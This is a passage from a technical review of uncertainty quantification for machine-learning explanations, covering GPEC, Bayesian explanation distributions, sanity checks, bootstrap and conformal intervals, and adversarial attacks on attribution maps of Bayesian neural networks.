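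Now suppose a strip of the "ill" class, 0.2 wide, runs between the two patients and ends 0.9 beyond them. The path along the boundary follows one side of the strip to its end, crosses over and comes back, so its length is 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.9 = 2.0. The kernel value falls to 0.14 and the variance rises to 0.98. The higher variance is reasonable because, if the patients differ in cholesterol, a small increase would move A towards the strip and B away from it, which makes A's attribution a poor guide to B's.

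| Boundary | Path length | Kernel value | Variance for B, no noise | Variance for B, noise variance 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Winding | 2.0 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Running the explainer on A with more perturbations would help if the boundary is straight, but would make almost no difference if it winds. If we explained another patient on B's side of the strip, with a boundary point 0.2 from B's, the variance would fall to about 0.33.

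### What the theorem covers

Hill and colleagues prove that bending a flat piece of the boundary lowers the kernel's similarity between inputs, which raises the uncertainty. They state the opposite in their abstract, apparently by mistake. The proof starts with $\rho=0$, where an input's distance from a boundary point does not affect the weight. Bending lengthens the paths along the boundary, so the average similarity falls. The kernel changes continuously with $\rho$, so the result also holds when $\rho$ is small enough.

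The theorem as stated has no such limit, but it can fail when $\rho$ is large. For example, if the boundary is flat along the horizontal axis, the inputs (−1, 2) and (1, 2) have nearest boundary points that are 2 apart, which gives a similarity of 0.14. If we push a narrow spike of the boundary up to (0, 1.9), the nearest boundary point to each input is close to the tip. The similarity rises to almost 1, although the boundary has become more complex.

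### Tests against other methods

Hill and colleagues compared GPEC with BayesLIME, BayesSHAP and CXPlain. *CXPlain* (Schwab and Karlen, 2019) trains a second model to predict how much masking each feature would raise the first model's error. It trains several of these explanation models on resampled data and uses the spread of their scores as the uncertainty. On 100 unseen MNIST images, pixels with wider uncertainty intervals tended to have larger errors in their importance ranking, even with only five explanation models. The spread reflects uncertainty from training the explanation models, so it need not respond to the shape of the decision boundary.

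The first test used an artificial boundary, $x_2=2\cos(10/x_1)$, which oscillates faster as $x_1$ approaches zero. GPEC's average uncertainty was highest for $x_1$ between −4 and 4, where the boundary is most complex. The other methods did not single out this region.

The next test used three tabular data sets with boosted decision trees and three image data sets with neural networks. Hill and colleagues trained each model at increasing levels of regularisation, a penalty that favours simpler models, and measured the average uncertainty. For the image models, the penalty was on large weights. The table shows how far the average uncertainty fell from no regularisation to the strongest setting.

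| Data set | GPEC | BayesSHAP | BayesLIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 26% | 0% | 2% |
| Online Shoppers | 56% | 0% | 5% |
| German Credit | 91% | 5% | 47% |
| MNIST | 67% | 68% | 70% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83% | 77% | 74% |
| CIFAR10 | 3% | not run | not run |

GPEC has a clear advantage on the tabular data, where CXPlain's uncertainty rose on all three datasets. On MNIST and Fashion MNIST, the Bayesian surrogates responded about as strongly as GPEC. Hill and colleagues suggest that regularising a neural network also makes its explanations more stable.

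In a case study, they trained a model to predict diabetes from survey and laboratory data on 3,329 people and explained its predictions with BayesLIME. For five patients with unusually low sodium, BayesLIME gave sodium almost no importance, but GPEC's uncertainty was in the middle third, so they recommended a closer look. However, the boundary part of the variance is the same for all 27 of a patient's features, so it cannot show that the sodium score in particular is doubtful.

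These tests show that GPEC responds to a complex boundary, as its kernel is designed to do. They did not measure whether attributions changed more for inputs with high GPEC uncertainty, or how often GPEC's intervals contained the right score. Such gaps are common. *Concerning Uncertainty* (Löfström, Löfström and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 46 studies of explanations with uncertainty estimates and found that they reported calibration, coverage and stability inconsistently.

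### Running cost

GPEC does most of its computation before it produces the first explanation. Training took 22 to 36 minutes on the tabular data sets, nearly all of it spent finding boundary points. On CIFAR10, training took more than four hours. CXPlain trained in under four minutes on every data set, and the Bayesian surrogates need no training.

After training, GPEC calculated the uncertainty for 100 Census inputs in 0.11 seconds, compared with 0.05 for CXPlain, 91 for BayesLIME and 140 for BayesSHAP. On 100 MNIST images, GPEC took 13 seconds, while BayesLIME and BayesSHAP each took almost 12 hours. But BayesLIME's time includes computing the attribution, whereas a GPEC user still has to run an explainer. Even without counting the explainer's time, GPEC would have to handle about 28,000 German Credit applicants before it saved time over BayesLIME, and the data set has only 1,000.

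### Rerun noise near the boundary

Madaan and colleagues studied how the decision boundary affects the variation in explanations between runs. In 94% of cases, an input's explanation varied less than that of the nearest point on the boundary. Explanations were especially unstable for inputs at nearly the same distance from several boundary points. Each run's perturbations reach a different mix of these points, and the boundary usually has a different slope at each one.

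They turned this into a rule that an explanation should be stable if the second-nearest boundary point is at least 5% farther away than the nearest. In a test on 1,000 inputs, 89.2% of the explanations predicted to be stable were stable, and the rule correctly identified 95.1% of all the stable ones. They also counted the boundary points within 5% of the nearest distance and averaged the counts for each model. Across five models of the diabetes data, this average had a correlation of 0.836 with the variation between runs.

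Both measures depend on how the program searches for boundary points, because a continuous boundary has no second-nearest point. Logistic regression has a flat boundary, yet its average count was 3.67. Still, the results suggest that GPEC's two sources of uncertainty are linked, since a winding boundary can also increase the explainer's noise.

Distance from the boundary is only a rough guide to how stable an explanation is. In random forests, *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) found wider attribution intervals for inputs whose two most likely classes had similar probabilities. But *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations differed between runs even for confident predictions. For one loan applicant whom a model confidently rejected, two runs of the same SHAP explainer had no top-three features in common.

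*ABLE* (2025) uses the boundary to compute the attribution itself. It generates pairs of points on opposite sides of the nearby boundary and fits a linear surrogate to them.

### Small changes to the input

How well GPEC detects instability under small input changes depends on $\rho$. The experiments used values from 0.01 to 0.1. At 0.1, a boundary point must be about 3.2 units away before its weight falls to 37%. For patients right beside the strip in the earlier example, the far side would have more than 99% of the near side's weight, so GPEC would treat A and B as almost identical. A larger $\rho$ would separate them, but the theorem may then not apply.

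GPEC can also miss a sharp corner, because its kernel measures the length of the boundary between two points and ignores how sharply it turns. The earlier model outputs the larger of two features, and its attributions reverse between (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51). If it predicts the positive class when its output exceeds 0.5, its decision boundary has a corner at (0.5, 0.5), and the boundary points nearest to these two inputs are only 0.02 apart along the boundary. With $\lambda=1$ and a very large $\rho$, explaining the first input would then reduce the variance for the second to 0.04, even though their attributions are reversed.

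The same reversal happens far from the boundary, between (0.91, 0.89) and (0.89, 0.91). An attribution can explain the output at any input, but GPEC uses only the inputs where the output equals 0.5.

### Data shift, sparse samples and attacks

Data shift can bring inputs far from the training data, and GPEC may not flag them as uncertain. If the boundary is flat, moving an input directly away from it multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which cancels when GPEC normalises them. An input 100 units from the boundary therefore has exactly the same boundary uncertainty as one 1 unit away, even with no training data nearby. An ordinary distance-based kernel would give the distant input a higher uncertainty. A change in the reference population, as in the recession example, can also change SHAP scores without moving the boundary.

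GPEC treats the trained model's boundary as known, but where data are scarce, equally accurate models may place it differently. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that SHAP scores from accurate models of different types disagreed most near decision boundaries. In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) use a model's epistemic uncertainty to identify regions where the boundary is poorly defined.

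Sampling the boundary adds further error. For neural networks, GPEC uses adversarial attacks on training images to find pairs of inputs on opposite sides of the boundary, then searches between them for the crossing point. On MNIST, this gives at most 950 boundary points per class in a 784-dimensional space. If the samples are too sparse, the graph can link points on opposite sides of a narrow strip. In the example with patients A and B, such a shortcut would reduce the path from 2.0 to 0.2 and the variance from 0.98 to 0.33, so GPEC would understate the uncertainty. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that limited computing time can make the boundary estimate less accurate or biased.

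They used attacks only to find boundary points and did not test GPEC under data shift or against someone trying to manipulate an explanation. Nobody appears to have run either test since. The kernel changes smoothly with the input, so a small perturbation like those of Ghorbani and colleagues would probably leave GPEC's uncertainty almost unchanged. The user could still take a high uncertainty as a warning, but only if it was already high for the original input.

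## Explanation distributions: one attribution map per plausible model

GPEC and the Bayesian surrogates treat the trained network's weights as fixed, although other weights could fit the data just as well and rely on different features. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (Chen, Yu and Muttaqi, 2026) gives an example with three networks drawn from an approximate posterior. All three received the same voltage recording, which contained flicker and a sag (a temporary drop in voltage). They classified it correctly and with similar uncertainty, but their attributions differed on whether the sag, the flicker or both had led to the classification.

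To measure this kind of disagreement, researchers draw many sets of weights, explain each network and treat the resulting maps as samples from a distribution. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) did this for LRP. Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, extended it to any attribution method. If $R_w(x)$ is the map for input $x$ under weights $w$, each sample comes from

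$$w^{(s)}\sim p(w\mid\mathcal{D}),\qquad R^{(s)}=R_{w^{(s)}}(x),\qquad s=1,\dots,S .$$

The method needs $S$ explanations instead of one, and Bykov and colleagues found that 100 gave stable results. It also works for an ordinary trained network, because Monte Carlo dropout or a Laplace approximation can provide the samples without retraining.

### Union and intersection maps

Because 100 maps are too many to compare by eye, Bykov and colleagues summarise them using percentiles at each pixel. They call the 5th-percentile map the intersection, because a pixel scores highly in it only if about 95% of the networks give that pixel a high score. They call the 95th-percentile map the union, because high scores from about 5% of the networks are enough.

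Suppose one pixel scores 0.8 in 90 networks and 0 in the other 10, while a second pixel scores 0.3 in all 100. The first pixel gets 0 in the intersection and 0.8 in the union. The second gets 0.3 in both, so the two maps rank the pixels in opposite orders.

Bykov and colleagues tested the summaries on 10,000 images of handwritten digits pasted onto random photographs. Only the digit should matter to the classifier, so they could check whether the relevance fell there. The table shows the share of positive relevance that lay on the digit and a ranking score, the probability that a random digit pixel outranks a random background pixel. Random maps score 0.25 and 0.50, respectively.

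| Map | Ensemble, share on digit | Ensemble, ranking | Dropout, share on digit | Dropout, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with mean weights | – | – | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Intersection | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Union | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

Almost all the positive relevance in the intersection map lies on the digit, but the map ranks pixels far worse than random. This is probably because scores vary more between networks on the digit than on the background. A digit pixel whose score ranges from −1 to 1 gets about −1 in the intersection and 1 in the union, while a background pixel that always scores near 0 gets 0 in both. If so, the union map ranks digit pixels highly largely because their scores vary between networks.

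The next test used tissue images from 200 lung cancer cases, in which pathologists had marked individual cancer cells. The ranking score was 0.65 for the network with mean weights, 0.61 for the 5th-percentile map and 0.72 for the 99th. These differences are small compared with the standard deviation across images, which was about 0.17. Bykov and colleagues suggest that a pathologist could start with the intersection map, which shows the most certain regions, and then use the union map to avoid missing small tumours. They did not test this with pathologists.

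The intersection map can also show that a model relies on something it shouldn't. In photographs of horses, a photographer's watermark remained highly relevant even at the 5th percentile, so at least 95% of the sampled networks relied on it. Its relevance is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one setting of the weights. The evidence is weaker if the samples come from dropout, because they are all variants of one trained network, and a retrained network might behave differently.

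Percentiles treat each pixel separately, so they can hide distinct patterns. Bykov and colleagues clustered the sampled maps for a picture of trousers and found seven groups, each highlighting different parts of the garment. An average over such groups may resemble none of them. In the credit example, the debt score was 4 with probability 0.82 and 5 with probability 0.18, so the average is 4.18, which is not the score under either model.

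### The average map and the average model

A user of a Bayesian neural network usually sees the average prediction of the sampled networks, so that average is the natural thing to explain. Explaining it directly would require holding all the networks in memory at once. Bykov and colleagues prove that for gradients, integrated gradients and the basic form of LRP, the map of the average prediction equals the average of the maps, except at isolated points such as kinks in the network's output. This holds because these methods are linear in the model's output. For example, the gradient of the average of two functions is the average of their gradients.

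KernelSHAP is also linear in the model when it uses all feature combinations. Averaging the two credit models with weights 0.82 and 0.18 gives $2.54a+1.18b+3.28ab$. For the applicant with both problems, the averaged model's debt score is 2.54 + 3.28/2 = 4.18, which equals the weighted average of the two models' debt scores.

The equality generally fails for a nonlinear method, such as LIME with a limit on the number of features, or Grad-CAM, which weights a network's internal feature maps by their gradients. Even taking absolute values can make it fail. If a feature's gradient is 1 in one network and −1 in another, the average of the absolute gradients is 1, but the average prediction has a gradient of 0. The average map shows that each network uses the feature, while the map of the average prediction shows that their effects cancel.

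Explaining the network with the mean weights can also give a different result. Suppose a tiny network computes $f(x)=uvx$, with a posterior split equally between $u=v=1$ and $u=v=-1$. Both networks compute $f(x)=x$ and have a gradient of 1, so their average also has a gradient of 1. But the mean weights are both 0, so the network with those weights has an output and a gradient of 0 everywhere.

### Separating model noise from explainer noise

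Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give a general definition. Let $q$ be any distribution over weights and $\tau_x$ the procedure that turns weights into a map for input $x$. The probability that the map falls in a set $A$ is

$$Q_x(A)=q\big(\{w:\tau_x(w)\in A\}\big),$$

which is the total probability of all the weights that produce such a map. The definition doesn't require $q$ to be a posterior. For a deep ensemble, it is the distribution of weights that training produces from random starting points.

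For explainers that sample at random, such as LIME, Chen and colleagues draw a random state $\xi$ along with each set of weights. The variance of the score at position $n$ then splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R[n])=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_w\big(\mathbb{E}_\xi[R[n]\mid w]\big)}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[\mathrm{Var}_\xi(R[n]\mid w)\big]}_{\text{explainer}} .$$

In the credit example, the model part of the variance for debt is 0.82 × 0.18 × (5 − 4)² = 0.148. If we run LIME with 100 equally weighted perturbations, the score's sampling variance is about 0.04 for the interaction model. It is zero for the additive model, because a linear surrogate fits a linear model exactly. The explainer part is then 0.82 × 0.04 = 0.033, and the total is about 0.18. With 10,000 perturbations, the explainer part almost disappears, but the total falls only to 0.148. BayesLIME's importance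 intervals cover only the explainer part. A deterministic method such as integrated gradients has only the model part.

Chen and colleagues ran LIME once per sampled network, so they could measure the total variation in the explanations but not how much came from explainer noise and how much from model uncertainty. Separating the two sources would take at least two runs per network. It would be worthwhile, because explainer noise calls for more perturbations and model uncertainty for more training data.

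### How many networks to draw

The average of $S$ sampled maps can be wrong because $S$ is too small or because the approximate posterior differs from the exact one. Let $P_x$ be the explanation distribution under the exact posterior, and take a numerical summary of a map, such as the score at one position. Call its average over the sampled maps $m_S$ and its average under $P_x$ $m^*$. Chen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

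$$|m_S-m^*|\ \le\ W_1(P_x,Q_x)+D\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2S}} .$$

$W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance we must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. $D$ is the largest possible difference between two maps. The bound assumes that the draws are independent and that the summary changes by no more than the map does.

For a score between 0 and 1, we can set $D=1$. With $\delta=0.05$, the sampling term is 0.30 for 20 draws and 0.61 for 5. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 185 draws, the same number of surrogates that QGraphLIME needed for that precision. A bound that covers all positions at once is looser: for a signal with 640 positions, it is 0.50 for 20 draws and slightly above 1 for 5, which is uninformative because the error cannot exceed 1. These are worst-case figures, and the real error may be much smaller.

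Drawing more networks does not reduce the approximation term. Suppose a Laplace approximation in the credit example covers only the interaction model. Every draw then gives a debt score of 4, while the exact distribution puts 18% of its probability on 5. The distance between the two distributions is 0.18, regardless of the number of draws.

Nobody can calculate this distance for a large network, because that would require the exact posterior, but it may be large. In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave like Bayesian Models?*, Pituk et al. (2025) found that variational inference, Laplace approximations and two other common methods forgot old data when updated in stages and lacked consistency properties that a true Bayesian method would have.

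The width of an approximate posterior can also depend heavily on tuning. Chen and colleagues had to multiply the curvature of their Laplace approximation by 17.5 billion because the unscaled version varied the weights too much. They chose this factor to make the sampled networks' confidence match the confidence on validation data. The spread of the explanations therefore depends on a setting that they tuned for predictions.

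### What a coverage band covers

The draws also give a range for each score. If we sort $S$ draws of the score at one position, a new draw from the same process falls between the $k$-th and the $\ell$-th with probability at least

$$\frac{\ell-k}{S+1} .$$

With 20 draws, the range from minimum to maximum covers a new draw with probability 19/21, or about 90%. With five draws, the probability is 4/6, or about 67%. This assumes only that the draws are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

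The guarantee applies to each position separately. In a signal with 640 positions, a new map would fall outside the band of 20 draws at about 61 positions on average.

It also covers only another draw by the same method, which may not be the true explanation. If the Laplace approximation in the credit example includes only the interaction model, the band for debt contains only the value 4, so it covers every new draw but misses the 5 that the additive model gives. An approximation that barely varies the weights would also produce a narrow band that covers all of its own draws.

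Chen and colleagues tested this self-coverage. In an ensemble of five networks, the range of four covered the fifth 60.1% of the time, against a theoretical 60%. A band labelled 90%, calculated from 20 draws, covered about 82% of new draws for both dropout and Laplace. The shortfall comes mostly from the small number of draws, because the 5th and 95th percentiles of 20 values lie close to the second lowest and second highest. Users should therefore check the number of draws as well as the label.

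### Locating disturbances in a power supply

Testing whether the summaries are faithful requires inputs with a known correct explanation. Chen and colleagues used simulated voltage recordings with 15 types of disturbance, such as sags, swells (temporary rises in voltage) and spikes. The simulation adds each disturbance to a clean wave, so its position is known exactly. They trained small convolutional networks on 12,960 recordings and explained the networks' predictions on 7,500 others by occlusion, sliding a 60-sample window along the signal.

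They scored each map in two ways. Relevance mass is the share of total relevance that lies inside the disturbance. Overlap is the number of positions shared by the disturbance and an equally large set of the highest-relevance positions, divided by the number of positions in at least one of the two sets. For a single map, an overlap of 0.30 means that about 46% of the highest-relevance positions are inside the disturbance.

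Eight disturbance types fill almost the whole recording, so nearly any map gets an overlap of 0.997. The table gives averages over the other seven.

| Source of networks | Overlap | Relevance mass |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.257 | 0.173 |
| Deep ensemble, 5 networks | 0.299 | 0.147 |
| Laplace, 20 draws | 0.257 | 0.165 |
| Dropout, 20 draws | 0.252 | 0.184 |

The ensemble's average map had better overlap than the single network's in all five test splits, but its relevance mass was lower. More of its highest scores fell within the disturbance, even though a larger share of its total relevance lay outside. Most of the gain in overlap came from swells (0.62 to 0.77), impulsive transients (0.01 to 0.10) and sags (0.29 to 0.36). Overlap fell for interruptions and oscillatory transients.

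This result supports averaging maps from several networks, but it is not evidence that users can judge from the spread of those maps which ones to trust. The closest evidence for that comes from interruptions, where a map of the relative disagreement between networks had an overlap of 0.33 with the interruption, compared with 0.11 for the average map. The networks disagreed most near the points where the voltage dropped out or returned. On spikes and swells, the disagreement map did much worse than the average map.

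A percentile of five maps is also crude, because by Chen and colleagues' formula the 5th percentile of five draws is the lowest one. The 5th-percentile map raised relevance mass from 0.147 to 0.193 but reduced overlap from 0.299 to 0.273. They suggest that it keeps the core of a disturbance, where the networks agree, and loses the edges.

Changing the explainer had a larger effect than changing the source of the networks. With the same ensemble, relevance mass was 0.15 for occlusion, 0.40 for Grad-CAM and 0.41 for LIME, and overlap was 0.30, 0.20 and 0.22 respectively. An explanation distribution built with one explainer does not include the disagreement between explainers.

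### Noise, scaling and time shifts

Chen and colleagues then altered the recordings and compared the ensemble's explanations before and after. They added random noise with a thousandth (30 dB) or a hundredth (20 dB) of the signal's power, scaled the signal by 5%, or shifted it by four samples, a sixteenth of a cycle. After a time shift, they realigned the maps before comparing them. The table covers the seven informative types. The movement column gives the average Wasserstein distance between the five scores at each position before and after the change.

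| Change to the signal | Correlation of average maps | Movement of the distribution | Change in overlap with the disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 30 dB | 0.29 | 0.497 | −0.095 |
| Noise, 20 dB | 0.11 | 0.562 | −0.104 |
| Amplitude × 1.05 | 0.66 | 0.115 | +0.004 |
| Amplitude × 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.090 | +0.020 |
| Shift of +4 samples | 0.82 | 0.007 | −0.019 |
| Shift of −4 samples | 0.82 | 0.006 | −0.004 |

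Noise changed the explanations far more than the other distortions did. At 20 dB, the average map had almost no correlation with the original, and the loss of overlap was more than twice the ensemble's advantage over a single network. Some of this may come from changed predictions, because the maps always explain the true class, even when the networks no longer predict it.

The movement column shows how far the distribution moved, but not whether it widened. If all five networks move together, the band stays narrow around a different map and the user gets no warning. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi's study of a Laplace posterior provides some evidence that the spread can serve as a warning. They found that the explanations spread out more with added noise and when a classifier trained on simulated signals received field recordings. None of these changes came from an attacker, who could search for a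 change that moves every sampled network's map in the same direction.

### Estimating the spread without sampling

If the noise is small, calculus can replace most of the sampling. Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, treat the attribution $e$ as a function of the input and the weights. If each input feature has independent Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$, a first-order approximation gives the covariance of the attribution as

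$$\mathrm{Var}(e)\approx\sigma^2 JJ^{\top},\qquad J_{ij}=\frac{\partial e_i}{\partial x_j} .$$

For noise in the weights, the formula is the same, with derivatives taken with respect to the weights.

Take gradient × input for the credit model, and treat debt and missed payments as continuous quantities. The attributions are $e_a=a(2+4b)$ and $e_b=b(1+4a)$. For the applicant with $a=b=1$, they are 6 and 5, and

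$$J=\begin{pmatrix}6&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

If each input has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the debt attribution has a variance of 0.01 × (6² + 4²) = 0.52, or a standard deviation of about 0.72. Noise in the missed payment contributes to that variance because the joint term links the two features.

Chiaburu and colleagues compared the formula with simulation for five attribution methods, on handwritten digits and a table of cars and their fuel consumption. They varied the standard deviation of the noise from a millionth to 0.5. For noise in the weights, the formula matched the simulation in every case. But they perturbed only the last layer's weights, and a network's output before any final softmax is linear in those. Most of the attributions are then linear in them too, which makes a first-order formula nearly exact. Noise in earlier layers would have been a harder test.

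For noise in the input, the results depended on the explanation method. The formula worked for occlusion on both data sets, and for integrated gradients and gradient × input on the car data. For plain gradients and guided backpropagation on the car data, it gave a variance of zero, as did the simulation when the noise was small. The network is piecewise linear, so its gradient stays constant until the noise moves the input into another linear region. A variance of zero therefore does not rule out a sudden change in the explanation under slightly larger noise.

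On the digits, the formula failed for all four gradient-based methods. It predicted that the variance would fall to zero as the noise did, but in the simulation the variance levelled off and stayed high even for the smallest noise. The plateau disappeared when Chiaburu and colleagues removed the network's ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. Even tiny noise can flip a unit that is exactly at its switching point, and a derivative calculated at that point does not capture the jump.

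These results are averages over only ten inputs per data set. The formula's main advantage is that a user who has calculated $J$ can obtain the variance for any noise level without computing more explanations. Calculating $J$ for one digit image still took more than 2,300 explanations, because the program changed each of the image's 2,352 input values in turn.

### Sanity checks with random weights and labels

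Without a correct explanation to compare against, researchers can still check whether an explanation's uncertainty rises when it should. *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye, 2024) proposes two tests. One replaces the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which erases what the network learned. The other trains a network on shuffled labels, which prevents it from learning the real task. In both tests, the standard deviation of the explanations should increase.

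They ran both tests on a small network that predicts California house prices, with networks sampled from four sources. DropConnect is a variant of dropout that switches off individual weights, and Flipout is a form of variational inference.

| Source of networks | Guided backpropagation, random weights | Guided backpropagation, random labels | LIME, random weights | LIME, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
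| Dropout | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| DropConnect | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Flipout | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Ensemble | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Only the ensemble passed every test. Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye conclude that dropout always passes too, but their own results on house prices contradict this. Flipout's uncertainty fell as they randomised more layers, so a user who relied on it would have trusted the randomised network's explanations more than the original's.

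Dropout did pass all the tests on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, but the criterion there was weaker because Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye measured only how much the map of standard deviations changed, not whether the values rose. In their example with integrated gradients, random weights made the map almost blank. That suggests the uncertainty fell, yet they counted the combination as a pass.

Passing the test is also limited evidence, because ensemble members with different random weights almost inevitably disagree. An ensemble could pass and still fail to distinguish good explanations from bad ones when its networks are properly trained.

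### Intervals for the best model's explanation

The methods so far measure how explanations vary across the networks a particular procedure produces. *But Are You Sure?* (Marx, Park and colleagues, 2023) instead tries to bound the explanation of the optimal model $f^*$, the one with the lowest expected loss on the whole population. This target suits a scientist who uses a model to learn about the world, because $f^*$ is the true relationship if the candidate models include that relationship and the loss function is suitable.

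Their most general method needs no prior. Suppose the data set is large enough that, with probability $1-\alpha$, the average training loss $L_n(f)$ of every candidate $f$ is within $\epsilon$ of its expected loss. The optimal model's training loss is then at most $2\epsilon$ above the lowest training loss, because the two losses being compared can each be off by at most $\epsilon$. It follows that the set

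$$C=\Big\{\phi(f):\ L_n(f)\le\min_{f'}L_n(f')+2\epsilon\Big\}$$

contains the optimal model's explanation $\phi(f^*)$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. To find the ends of the range, Marx and colleagues train models to fit the data while pushing the explanation as high or as low as possible.

The range can be very wide. The lender's past applicants had either both problems or neither, so every model $w_1a+w_2b+w_3ab$ whose coefficients sum to 7 fits the data perfectly. The debt score is $w_1+w_3/2$, which can be anything from 0 to 7 even if we forbid negative coefficients. The interval from 4 to 5 in the earlier example was narrower only because we considered just two models.

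A prior can narrow the range. If we can also draw exact samples from the posterior, an ordinary credible interval contains the explanation with the stated probability, given the data. Nobody can draw exact samples for large networks, so Marx and colleagues offer a third method, based on conformal prediction, that needs only the prior. Its guarantee is weaker because it holds on average over models and data sets drawn from the prior, not for the particular data set we have.

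A bootstrap avoids priors and posteriors by resampling the data, retraining the model on each sample and explaining each retrained model. RoSHAP (2026) is a recent example. A bootstrap reflects the limited amount of data, unlike an ensemble that varies only the random seed. For example, changing the seed in an ordinary linear regression with a single best solution would produce no spread in the explanations, however few records there were.

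Resampling can still give a narrow range around the wrong answer. Marx and colleagues simulated data with three features. Only the first affected the outcome, though the second was highly correlated with it. They fitted linear models to 100 subsamples and calculated each feature's average absolute Shapley value. The models consistently underestimated the first feature's importance, so the range of the 100 explanations excluded the true value, but all three of Marx and colleagues' intervals included it.

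Marx and colleagues' guarantees also apply only to the population the data came from, so they would no longer hold if a recession changed the relationship between debt and default.

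## Do Bayesian neural networks resist attacks on their explanations?

An attacker can change the average attribution map of a Bayesian neural network only by changing the maps of many sampled networks at once. Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2021), in *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks*, argued that this is hard because the weaknesses attackers exploit differ between networks and cancel in the average. Their experiments supported the claim, including for attacks aimed directly at the explanation. But Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, found that closely related results on the robustness of predictions came from faulty attacks.

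### Attacks on predictions and on maps

Let $L(x,w)$ be the loss, which is high when the network with weights $w$ gives the correct class a low probability. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step that raises it:

$$\tilde x=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(x,w).$$

If three pixels have loss gradients of 0.5, −0.01 and 0, and $\epsilon=0.1$, FGSM changes them by 0.1, −0.1 and 0, because it uses only the sign of each gradient.

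Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this with a smaller step $\alpha$. After each step, it moves any pixel that has changed by more than $\epsilon$ back to the limit:

$$\tilde x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Proj}_{\epsilon}\big(\tilde x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\tilde x_t,w)\big).$$

An attack on an explanation replaces the loss with a measure of how much the map has changed. Carbone and colleagues used three such attacks. The top-k attack lowers the total relevance of the pixels that originally ranked highest, and the target-region attack raises the relevance of a randomly chosen region. The beta attack makes the map more like that of another image, with a penalty for changing the prediction.

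Sarpong and Commey write that an explanation map can change a lot while the prediction barely changes, because a piecewise linear network's output is continuous but its gradient jumps at the borders between pieces.

### The share of top pixels that survives

Carbone and colleagues measured how many of the most relevant pixels stay the same after an attack. If $\mathrm{Top}_k(R)$ is the set of the $k$ percent of pixels with the largest absolute relevance in map $R$, the score is

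$$\frac{|\mathrm{Top}_k(R(x))\cap\mathrm{Top}_k(R(\tilde x))|}{|\mathrm{Top}_k(R(x))|} .$$

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the top 20% contains about 157. If 110 of those are still in the top 20% after the attack, the score is 0.70. Two unrelated maps would score about 0.20 by chance, or 0.60 if we compared the top 60%, as Carbone and colleagues did for the beta attack. The score also ignores signs, so a pixel that changes from strong evidence for a class to strong evidence against it still counts toward the score.

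In one example, an FGSM attack on a digit did not change the prediction of either an ordinary network or a BNN. The score using the top 30% of pixels was 0.46 for the ordinary network's map and 0.68 for the BNN's.

### Why the gradients should cancel

Most combinations of pixel values look like noise. Images of digits occupy only a small part of the space of possible images, and theorists model this part as a lower-dimensional surface called the data manifold. The training data determine how the output should change along this surface, but not when an input leaves it. Networks that fit the data equally well can therefore have large and conflicting gradients off the manifold.

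For example, suppose images have two pixels and the second pixel is zero in every training image. The data manifold is then the horizontal axis. Three invented networks fit the data perfectly and have these gradients at one training image:

| Network | First pixel (along the data) | Second pixel (off the data) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | −1 |
| C | 1 | −3 |
| Average | 1 | 0 |

Network A's gradient map ranks the second pixel first, even though that pixel never varied in training. Raising it by 0.1 increases A's output by about 0.4 and lowers C's by about 0.3, but barely changes the average output. The average map correctly ranks the first pixel first.

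Carbone and colleagues' theorem is that this cancellation is exact in an idealised limit. For an infinitely wide BNN with unlimited training data, complete training and an uninformative prior,

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(w\mid\mathcal D)}\big[\nabla_x^{\perp}f(x,w)\big]=0$$

at every point $x$ on the manifold, where $\nabla_x^{\perp}$ is the part of the gradient perpendicular to it. In outline, for every setting of the weights that fits the data, there is another with the same outputs on the manifold and the opposite perpendicular gradient. Both fit equally well and the prior favours neither, so their contributions cancel.

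For gradients to cancel, each must have an opposite partner, and the posterior must give the two equal probability. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, stress the second requirement and describe the earlier cancellation result for predictions as a conjecture. They prove the result for data on a flat subspace, using the fact that an infinitely wide BNN behaves like a Gaussian process.

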